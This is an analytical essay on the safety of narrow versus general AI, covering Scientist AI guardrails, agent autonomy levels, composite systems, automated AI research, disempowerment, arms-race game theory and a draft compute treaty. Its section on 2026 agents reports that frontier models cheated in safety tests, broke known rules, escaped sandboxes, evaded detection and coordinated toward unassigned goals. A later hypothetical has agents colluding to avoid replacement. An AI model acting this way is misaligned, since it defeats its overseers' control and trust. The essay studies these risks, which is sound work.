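Soares and Yudkowsky apply the argument to medicine in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that an AI system with good intuitions about drugs and little initiative might cure Alzheimer's disease through simple drug discoveries. Cancer seems to them more likely to need a system that deeply understands human biology. For ageing, they argue, the system would have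 to be persistent and strategic. They give no firm way to tell which diseases need which kind of system, so their argument leaves open how much tools could do for medicine.

Soares also explains why a tool can't hand over a complete plan. Suppose a research project needs 20 experiments, each with three possible results. A plan that covered every sequence of results would have about 3.5 billion branches (3²⁰). A scientist who waits for each result has to respond to only 20 results. Some results would also change how the scientist thinks about the problem, and nobody could write that part of the plan beforehand. The system therefore has to keep thinking as the project goes on.

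But people could ask the tool for advice after every experiment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that Soares was mixing two meanings of "want". If people ask a language model how to achieve something, it will suggest ways around obstacles, and it will do the same if they ask how to achieve the opposite, so they can control what it pursues by changing the request. The dangerous kind of wanting is a goal that people can't change and that leads a system to undermine their tests. Christiano thinks more powerful systems are more likely to have such goals, especially if training rewards them in many different situations, but he doesn't think success at long tasks means a system has them.

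This seems right, although asking for advice at each step protects people only if they can judge the advice. If the tool's next step makes sense only as part of a strategy that nobody understands, approving the step is close to letting an agent carry out the strategy. One suggestion in the same discussion was to train a system for a six-month project by having people rate an hour of its actions at a time. Training would reward steps that looked sensible to the reviewers rather than whatever eventually produced the result. This should make hidden long-term goals less likely, but it might make the system worse at the project.

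In their essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Ben Edelman make a different case against the need for long-term goals. They distinguish work that people can judge once it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategies that take years to evaluate. They expect AI to be much more useful for the first kind, so an AI engineer would be worth more than an AI chief executive. They argue that the world is so chaotic that, beyond a short time, even a far more intelligent planner can't predict it any better than a simple rule of thumb. People using short-term AI systems could therefore compete with an AI system that has long-term plans.

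Swedish military entrance tests provide some evidence that intelligence isn't the main requirement for running a large organisation. Male chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had an average cognitive score of 6.7, compared with 7.4 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much. But the heads of the smallest companies in the data scored only 5.8, so intelligence may still help. Differences among humans are also a poor guide to what a much more intelligent system could do.

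Barak and Edelman's proposal would cover most of what people want from narrow tools, because people can judge designs, forecasts and proofs once they are finished. Their argument is weaker for projects such as curing ageing, where someone has to keep deciding, over years, which results to pursue. Barak and Edelman would leave those decisions to people.

### A predictor without goals

Scientist AI is meant to be a very intelligent system that has no goals, even when it answers difficult questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that loss of control requires all three properties of an agent: intelligence, goal-directedness, and ways to act in the world. Aguirre would let developers remove any one of his three dangerous properties, whereas Bengio and his co-authors try to eliminate the system's goals and restrict its actions to giving probabilities. They keep its intelligence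 broad, so Scientist AI is not a narrow system.

The system has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories that explain the available data. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data well, and if two fit equally well, it gives the longer one much less weight. The inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories instead of using only the best one.

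Suppose someone asks whether a new drug would cause serious harm, and three theories of how it works remain plausible:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of serious harm if true | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 6.0% |

The overall estimate of the risk is 8.1%. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have estimated 1%.

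The same method could be used to check agents' actions. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a separate program would block the action if that probability was above a limit people had set. If the limit were 5%, the averaged estimate in the example would be high enough to block the drug. The system could also check its own answers. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system would compare the probability of harm if it answered with the probability if it didn't, and would refuse if answering raised the risk too much.

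LawZero has two main ideas for keeping goals out of the predictor. The first is to separate facts from claims in the training data, so that "someone wrote that the earth is flat" could be true without the earth being flat. The predictor would learn to explain what people write, including their lies and attempts to manipulate, without learning to imitate them. The second is to train the predictor without regard to the consequences of its predictions. LawZero illustrates the risk with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be right. A predictor that learned only from fixed data would never be rewarded for making its predictions come true.

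This is a much more specific answer to Yudkowsky than Karnofsky had. The system in the patient example could make its prediction come true by announcing it. People could ask Scientist AI what would happen if it had no influence on the world, so that its prediction would not depend on how the patient reacted to hearing it. Someone could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having another program do it. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and calls for laws and treaties as well as technical safeguards.

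The paper also says that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. This avoids the problem of a weak system overseeing a stronger one, but it means a guardrail for superintelligent agents would have to be superintelligent itself. People would then be relying entirely on its lack of goals to keep it safe.

For narrow agents, the paper suggests more modest measures. Developers could train an agent on limited data or distil it from a general model, and then restrict its actions to its own field, such as driving a car or operating a robot in a drug laboratory. Scientist AI could check the agent's actions as an extra precaution. The paper doesn't claim that these measures would remove all the risk, only that such agents might be safe to operate if their abilities were limited enough.

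By late 2026 LawZero had an argument for Scientist AI but little experimental evidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which LawZero announced in July, gives a mathematical case that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold. The argument is that a predictor would have to coordinate dishonest answers to cause serious harm, but its training would penalise inaccurate probabilities and give it no reason to coordinate. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The July paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

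Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA would donate computing power for training and testing the main components at scale. This matters because, when the 2025 paper appeared, researchers had tried the methods for weighing theories only on small problems. LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Such a guardrail might be useful much sooner than a new kind of AI, but one based on an existing model would not fully benefit from LawZero's training method.

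### What companies chose to build

Companies began marketing agents heavily in late 2024. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five levels of AI agent by how much of a program the model controls. A travel service could operate at any of these levels.

| Level | What the model decides | What the travel service might do |
|---|---|---|
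| Simple processor | Only what its answer says | Display some routes |
| Router | Which part of a program runs | Send a question to the train or flight section |
| Tool call | Which function to use, and with what inputs | Search for trains to a given city on Friday |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Compare trains, buy a ticket and rebook after a cancellation |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Write its own program to get a ticket for a sold-out train |

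Mitchell and her co-authors argue that the risk to people rises with each transfer of control to an AI system, and that developers should not build systems with the highest level of autonomy. Many companies were moving toward that level. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists similar announcements from Microsoft, Google and xAI, and reports that two OpenAI researchers said in July 2025 that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself. By late 2026 the leading general models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

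This is good evidence for Gwern's economic argument, at least for general models. Companies turned these models into agents because customers and investors wanted agents, and Drexler had expected some developers to do this. It happened without any tool recommending it, so Armstrong's argument isn't needed to explain the change. The evidence on narrow tools goes against Gwern's argument. AlphaFold has been a tool for more than five years, and Google DeepMind's hurricane model still makes forecasts for people to interpret. Neither would become much more useful if it could send emails or write software.

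### How agents behaved in 2026

The agents that companies built sometimes break rules to finish their tasks. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of cybersecurity skills, which it defined as going outside the limits of the task or doing something the rules prohibited. Nobody had told the models to cheat, but all five did, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When researchers asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. At least two of the models broke rules they knew about. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions that it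 treated as acceptable. AISI used another model to detect the cheating, which may have missed some cases.

Agents also acted outside the tasks that developers had set. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped from restricted environments, tried to avoid detection and worked together towards goals that nobody had given them. In other cases, agents met a restriction during ordinary work and found a way round it instead of stopping.

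According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same, because more capable models could cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect. If agents cheated in 1% of a million runs, for example, there would be 10,000 cases, and each could do more damage as the agents became more capable.

These results show that short-term goals aren't enough to keep an agent within its limits, which is a problem for anyone who relies on Barak and Edelman's distinction. They don't show that the models are planning to take control, because an agent that breaks a rule to pass a test may have no goal beyond passing it.

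We can learn very little about narrow tools from these results, because all the models were general ones that could choose how to complete a task. AlphaFold can get a structure wrong, but it can't break into another computer to look up the answer. Narrow agents fall between narrow tools and general models. The agent that learned to go to a coin's usual place had the wrong goal, but it could do nothing outside its game. A self-driving car could learn a bad habit that caused crashes, but it couldn't hide the evidence in the company's records. That protection depends on what the car's software can access, and a company could remove it by letting a general agent manage both the cars and the records.

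## Can safe parts add up to an unsafe whole?

Tests of a self-driving car can't show what will happen once someone connects it to other systems. Even if every system in use is narrow, tested and well behaved, people could still lose control through what the systems do together, through what they build, or by depending on them too much. A small group could also use them to control everyone else.

### Abilities that no single system has

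*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how several limited agents could write a financial report that none of them could write alone. One agent manages the job and asks a second to find market news and company filings, a third to extract the revenue and income figures, and a fourth to run code that looks for trends. The manager then combines the results. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, think AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that pass each task to whichever can do it best.

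The same mechanism can produce unwanted abilities. Suppose one program finds people's addresses and relatives, another writes convincing messages, a third imitates voices and a fourth makes payments. All four have honest uses, but someone who connected them could run a fraud almost automatically. A tester who examined each program separately might find nothing wrong.

Testing every combination of services is impossible, because just thirty can form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and more than a billion groups in total. A company that builds its own composite system can ignore nearly all of these, because it knows which parts it has connected. The problem is much harder on an open network, where agents can find each other and buy each other's services.

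Tomašev and colleagues worry most about open networks, since a patchwork AGI that nobody planned might also go unnoticed. It could develop slowly as agents gained skills, or suddenly if someone introduced a better program for dividing up the work. Tests of individual agents might show no change. The researchers suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. A network that included people would still be a weaker form of patchwork AGI if it set its own objectives and hired them only for narrow jobs.

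The evidence that large teams can achieve more comes mainly from general agents, such as the roughly 10,000 that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It doesn't show that many specialists would add up to a general intelligence. So far, general ability has mostly appeared inside single models. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, most models could handle only software tasks that took a person less than three hours, which made teamwork look more necessary than it does now. A patchwork of specialists might still matter if the capabilities of individual systems were capped, because people could use one to get around the cap.

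A combined ability also needs something to direct it, which in the financial example is the managing agent. If a person or a simple program had that role, the whole would resemble Drexler's design services, for which people choose the goals. If a general agent had it, the whole could be highly autonomous, general and capable even if every other part were narrow. Anyone who certifies a composite system should therefore examine the part that assigns tasks most closely.

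### Collusion between narrow systems

Bengio and his co-authors suggest in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that developers could keep a narrow agent from escaping by choosing a field that gives it no expertise in hacking or persuasion. But they warn that another agent might have the missing skill. If two agents can both get more of what they want by cooperating at people's expense, it is rational for them to cooperate even if nobody programmed them to.

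Suppose an agent that runs a company's warehouse has learned to avoid being replaced. Neither it nor the company's security agent could do much alone, but the warehouse agent could benefit from the security agent's access to the company's servers, and the security agent could benefit from extra computers that the warehouse agent can order.

For this kind of collusion, both agents need goals that extend beyond their tasks, enough knowledge to recognise what the other can offer, and a way to communicate. A weather model has none of these. A narrow agent might have the wrong goal, but if its knowledge is limited to driving, it can't recognise how a security program could help it. The agents that worked together in 2026 towards goals nobody had given them were general models.

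However, narrow programs can coordinate without communicating. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by reacting to the market. This is better evidence than any story about escaping agents, because the programs only needed to be able to set prices. The harm is much smaller, though. Customers pay too much, but the programs don't stop anyone from switching them off.

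### Can people monitor the whole?

Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human that composite systems can make AI easier to control. People can't easily follow what happens inside a large neural network, but they can read, log and block the requests that one program sends to another. Some parts can be black boxes, as long as people can monitor how the parts work together.

Tomašev and colleagues agree that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI. They propose controlled markets in which each agent has an identity tied to a legal owner and a tamper-proof log records what it does. Firewalls would separate different kinds of work, so that an agent that runs code couldn't directly call one with access to data. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop activity if, for example, agents suddenly began trading with one another much faster than usual.

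This reply is good for a composite that somebody designed, such as a hospital's or a power company's, but weaker for an open network with no operator. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that a market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and every channel that lets useful work out could also let harm out.

Human approval can't protect all of those channels. If 1,000 agents each sent 100 approval requests a day, and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the operator would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. Most operators would probably use another AI system to review the requests, and would then need to know whether they could trust it.

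### Systems that build other systems

A program that only writes code and runs experiments could cover as narrow a subject as one that predicts storms, yet if it does AI research, it could produce a general agent. The main safety advantage Aguirre sees in narrow systems is that people can predict their scope, and that advantage doesn't apply to such an agent.

Bengio and his co-authors explain why progress could then become very fast. If AI systems became as good as a company's best researchers, the company could run many copies of them on the computers it had used to train them, which would speed up work on the next generation. There might be little time between human-level AI and something far more powerful. Drexler also expected automated research, but with people setting its direction.

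In 2026 several organisations tried to measure how far this had gone. They studied general models, so their results show what AI can do in research but not whether an AI specialised in coding could do the same.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Share of its research and development that Claude led in August | 26% |
| METR, November | Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models on well-defined tasks | About twice the earlier pace |
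| OpenAI, July | Whether any of its GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement | None did |

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic presented the figure as one of several ways to make AI development visible. Campbell (2026) also reported it in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

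If the 26% of work that Claude led is a share of working time, and Claude did it instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Doubling the speed would also require AI to help with the work that people still led.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found something like this in an 11-week study of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. According to a summary by Globaia, AI mostly helped researchers and could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

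The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

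The result still matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which define a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Acceleration meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, thinks this has already happened (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

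OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) was less dramatic, rating all three models below OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's estimate, because OpenAI was rating what its own models could do, while METR was measuring how fast another company's models were improving.

Inventing new methods seems to be harder for AI than carrying out known ones. By July 2026 agents could do the engineering that AI research requires, but they still struggled with other critical parts of the work. The AI company Prime Intellect tested several models as researchers without giving them internet access. Some chose better experiments than others and interpreted noisy results more carefully, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The ideas that worked best all resembled ones already published.

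This weakness is a reason to doubt that the acceleration will compound as quickly as Cotra's extrapolation assumes. It is much less reassuring for people who want to stop at narrow tools, because general systems already exist and many developers know how to make them. If the world went back to narrow tools, a coding system would only have to help someone repeat known work, which AI already does well.

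The best reply is that training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips as well as code, and the people who own the chips can refuse to provide them. Companies could also exclude AI research from the uses they permit. That would be easier for those who see tools as the end goal than for those who want AI to help make stronger AI safe, because safety research also consists largely of writing code, training models and running experiments. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, concludes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so at least one leading developer accepts that this is a danger.

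Outsiders might not find out in time if oversight failed. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Almost all the evidence about automated research depends on what companies choose to release.

### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario that doesn't require anyone to connect the wrong systems or build a forbidden one. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. For example, a customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and because the customer has earned money by doing something useful. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about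 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%.

If AI did most of the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers. They would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what workers wanted. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. The companies that profited could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

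Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, either of which could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions throughout. In the milder one, people stay well off through investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

Whether narrow systems could cause this depends on how many there are. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved to more complex ones. They think AI is different because it may compete with people at nearly all mental work. A few excellent narrow systems would resemble the earlier machines, but thousands could together cover as much work as one general system, even if each were limited in what it could do.

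Competition could also push people to hand decisions over to AI. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who relies on AI because competitors do, and who is eventually reduced to clicking "yes, go ahead". He is writing about AGI, but a company might end up in a similar position with separate programs for hiring, pricing and purchasing, if each did better than the company's managers. After some years, the company might employ nobody who could do those jobs without the programs.

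The case rests more on reasoning about incentives than on evidence that the process has begun. Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, despite extensive automation. If the economy has weak links, as Jones and Tonetti argue, the tasks that only people can do should become more valuable as machines make everything else cheaper. That would protect people's influence as long as enough of those tasks remained, although displaced workers would compete for them.

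Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, arguing that scenarios like this one include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that might correct it. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often organised against changes that threatened them. Expectations can also affect what happens. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. People might likewise react to the prospect of powerful AI before it arrives.

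This makes a smooth decline less likely, but Jedlička expects that the reaction itself could be highly disruptive. Kulveit and colleagues think people may notice what is happening and still fail to coordinate, and they say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" to stop it. One advantage of narrow systems is that an institution can take back one function at a time if it has kept people who know how to do the work. Keeping them might cost little, since in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, reserving a few essential tasks for people hardly reduced income for decades.

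### Tools in the wrong hands

A narrow system can do great harm even under perfect control if the person controlling it intends harm. Aguirre points out in Keep The Future Human that someone with enough money could already try to hire chemists to make a weapon, but would have to find them and persuade them to break the law. AI could give many more people both the skill and the loyalty they would need.

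An AI system can contribute to harm without having a goal of its own. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that someone could misuse Scientist AI to design biological weapons or tailor propaganda to particular voters. They also explain that defence might be slower than attack, because even if AI helped scientists find a vaccine quickly, clinical trials and manufacturing would still take months.

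Making an AI system narrow gives little protection when its specialty is the dangerous subject. Developers can filter material on biological threats out of a general model's training data, but a tool for biological design may need some of that knowledge for its legitimate work. Its developers would have to rely more on controlling who can use it and what they can ask.

Dangerous knowledge can also appear before other dangerous abilities. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in areas of biological and chemical risk, although none reached the company's threshold for self-improvement. These are general models, so their ratings don't measure the risk from narrow tools, but they suggest that preventing AI from improving itself would not be enough to prevent misuse.

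Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough to prevent this kind of misuse, as long as developers manage access responsibly. A user who wants to make a weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which gives other people a chance to notice. But restricting access leaves fewer people in control of powerful tools.

Governments have always needed soldiers, officials and police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues note that even abusive past systems depended on people, which gave people some influence over them. A ruler with separate narrow systems for watching citizens, censoring messages and flying armed drones would need far fewer people to cooperate. Each system could pass every safety test, and the ruler could switch any of them off, but everyone else would have lost control.

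Publishing the models for anyone to use would spread the power but also remove the safeguards. Aguirre doubts it would spread the power very far, because Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems even though open alternatives exist. He prefers public or nonprofit developers, government funds that own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. These measures could help in a democracy, but they offer little protection against a government that is unwilling to share power, because they need its cooperation.

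### How strong is the objection?

Critics of the narrow AI approach argue that making tools more capable would itself create the control problem the approach is meant to avoid. This argument is weak if it rests on capability alone, because chess programs have been far better than any human for many years and nobody has trouble stopping one.

A more careful version of the objection is that particular combinations create the problem, and this is much harder to answer. A wide range of skills becomes dangerous when something directs those skills towards a goal and can act before people can check what it is doing. These properties can be spread across several systems. Better tools make such combinations easier to assemble. The combinations also become harder to track as tools are added, since going from 30 services to 60 raises the number of possible pairs from 435 to 1,770.

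AI research is the most serious case because a good coding system, known methods and enough chips could be all it takes to produce the kind of agent the plan is meant to avoid. Collusion between truly narrow systems is the least convincing case, since systems with the knowledge to plan it would hardly be narrow. Misuse differs from both because a more capable tool can be more dangerous in the wrong hands even if nobody connects it to anything, though the problem there is what people do with AI they control.

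The objection therefore defeats any plan that only tests systems one at a time and permits whatever passes, but not a plan that also limits how people connect systems, who may use them to build AI, and which decisions people may hand over to them. Governments would then have to supervise how companies use AI as well as what they build.

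## Could developers and states hold to the limits?

A developer that stops at limited systems has to hope that its rivals will stop too. Suppose two developers each choose whether to stop or to build a general system far beyond human level. If both stop, each gets a benefit worth 3. If only one builds, it gets 4, while the other falls behind and gets 0. If both build, each gets 2. Each developer does better by building whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other stops and 2 instead of 0 if the other builds. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both developers build and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped.

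A government can end such a contest between companies in its own country by restricting both. Nobody has that power over the United States and China, so a contest between states is harder to end.

### What if the winner can't control what it builds?

The example assumes that whoever builds the system keeps control of it. Suppose instead that each project has an independent probability p of ending in loss of control, which leaves both sides with −10 no matter who caused it. Building alone is then worth 4(1 − p) − 10p, which falls below 3 once p passes about 7%. If the rival is building anyway, building too becomes worse than holding back once p passes about 17%.

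| What the two sides do | Payoff if p = 0 | If p = 10% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One builds alone | 4 for the builder | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both build | 2 each | −0.3 | −2.3 |
| One stops while the other builds | 0 for the one that stops | −1.0 | −2.0 |

At a 10% risk, each side prefers to stop if it expects the other to stop, and to build if it expects the other to build. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is one. At 20%, stopping is better whatever the rival does. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how narrow systems could help. If better tools raised the value of stopping together from 3 to 3.5, a side that expected its rival to stop would prefer to stop too once the risk passed about 4%, instead of 7%.

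Aguirre and Tegmark think the risk is far higher than any of these figures. Aguirre argues that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it, and that if humanity lost control to AI, the American government and the Chinese Communist Party would lose control of their countries too. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from late 2025, Tegmark described two races. One is for economic and military dominance, which he thinks countries can win with controllable tools. The other is to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which he called a "suicide race". He expects China's leaders to stay out of the second race because they would never let a company build something that might overthrow them. His evidence is thin and includes a second-hand story from Elon Musk about a meeting with Chinese officials.

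In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, develop a more detailed model of two states, one ahead of the other. They find that the pressure to race is greatest when the two are nearly level, and that the state behind may keep racing even when the state ahead would rather pause. A pause becomes more attractive if winning brings a smaller advantage or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. They concede that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited. In their model, states' behavior depends on how dangerous their leaders believe superintelligence to be, so a government that shares Aguirre's view will behave very differently from one that doesn't.

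Even a government that takes the danger seriously might build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. The example also suggests that inspections under an agreement don't have to be perfect, only good enough to convince these leaders that China's chance of building one is below 10%. If they thought it was 5%, they would do better to hold back.

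Racing has dangers besides loss of control. Katzke and Futerman point out that if China could steal the American system, the US would lose its lead, and if China couldn't, it might attack before the US finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

### Where could the law draw a line?

An agreement has to specify what it forbids. Two hard cases are a general model that a company sells as a medical tool and a narrow system that needs enormous computing power, such as a very detailed weather model.

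| Basis of the rule | General model sold as a medical tool | Narrow system that needs huge computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Covered, if the rule counts the training of the underlying model | Covered by mistake, unless regulators exempt it |
| Measured capability | Covered, if testers examine the underlying model | Allowed, if the tests measure general skills |
| Autonomy | Allowed, although someone could turn it into an agent | Allowed for a weather model, but not for a self-driving car |
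| High autonomy, generality and capability together | Allowed while it stays passive | Allowed |

Training compute is the easiest of these to measure. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on all the computation behind a model's output, and a separate limit on how fast a model may run. No system had reached that cap as of early 2025. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap.

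Any fixed cap on compute loses its effect as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Compute is also the wrong measure for the weather model in the second hard case. Regulators could exempt the model, but someone would first have to decide that it was narrow, and a simple numerical cap was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

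Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but note that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Regulators would learn what a system could do only once it existed. Aguirre points out that by then its owners would have spent a fortune on it and be under great pressure to use it, and others might try to steal it. A rule based on autonomy alone would be easy to get around, since customers can turn a passive model into an agent.

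Aguirre proposes to deter developers from combining all three properties. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they had been careful, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it had sufficient guarantees. For the medical tool, that test would be useful only if it applied to the underlying model as well as the product. Aguirre would regulate systems with expertise in dangerous subjects, such as virology, more strictly even if they were narrow and passive.

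This rule fits the danger better than a compute cap, but is much harder to enforce because lawyers could argue for years about whether a system is "general". Liability also can't undo a catastrophe. Aguirre accepts this, and wants licences for powerful systems and compute caps as a backstop. Regulators could use compute to decide which systems deserve a closer look and the three properties to decide what happens to them, which seems better than relying on either alone.

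### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to put such limits into legal language. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so they would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

| Training | Rule |
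|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and developers may use only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The technical body could allow specialised systems, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, to exceed the main cap under supervision. Researchers could work freely on drug discovery, climate models or robots for particular tasks, but could not design more efficient AI chips or look for much better ways to train general models. These rules are close to a legal distinction between narrow and general AI, but officials would have to settle the difficult cases, and the US and China could each veto their decisions.

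People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already exceeded the cap by mid-2025. Developers had released many of these for anyone to download, so Scher and colleagues saw no realistic way to stop people from running them. They also thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough that running them would greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence.

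That assumption became less plausible a year later, when Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can do a substantial part of AI research, governments have to control their use as well as their training, which requires more intrusive monitoring. A treaty signed in late 2026 would therefore need stronger checks than the one they wrote, or would have to take some existing models out of use.

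Verification depends mainly on chips, which are much easier to find than software. It would work roughly like this:

1. Within 120 days, each country registers every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and moves it to a declared site if necessary. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
2. Inspectors watch chip factories and follow new chips to declared sites. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.
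3. At each site, inspectors use cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see if they get the same result. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model.
4. Operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify.
5. Officials interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers.

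Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips might become quite difficult to detect, and a hidden cluster of about 100 could complete a banned training run in about four months. They set the cap below the level they considered dangerous with 2025 methods, so one such run would not necessarily be a disaster, but this margin would shrink if methods kept improving.

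If a country cheated, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that a country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and that the others could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. A country that had decided to race might not cooperate. MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all this at once, and suggests that the US and China begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then share information about large training runs and test ways of verifying limits.

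### The missing 1.5% of chips

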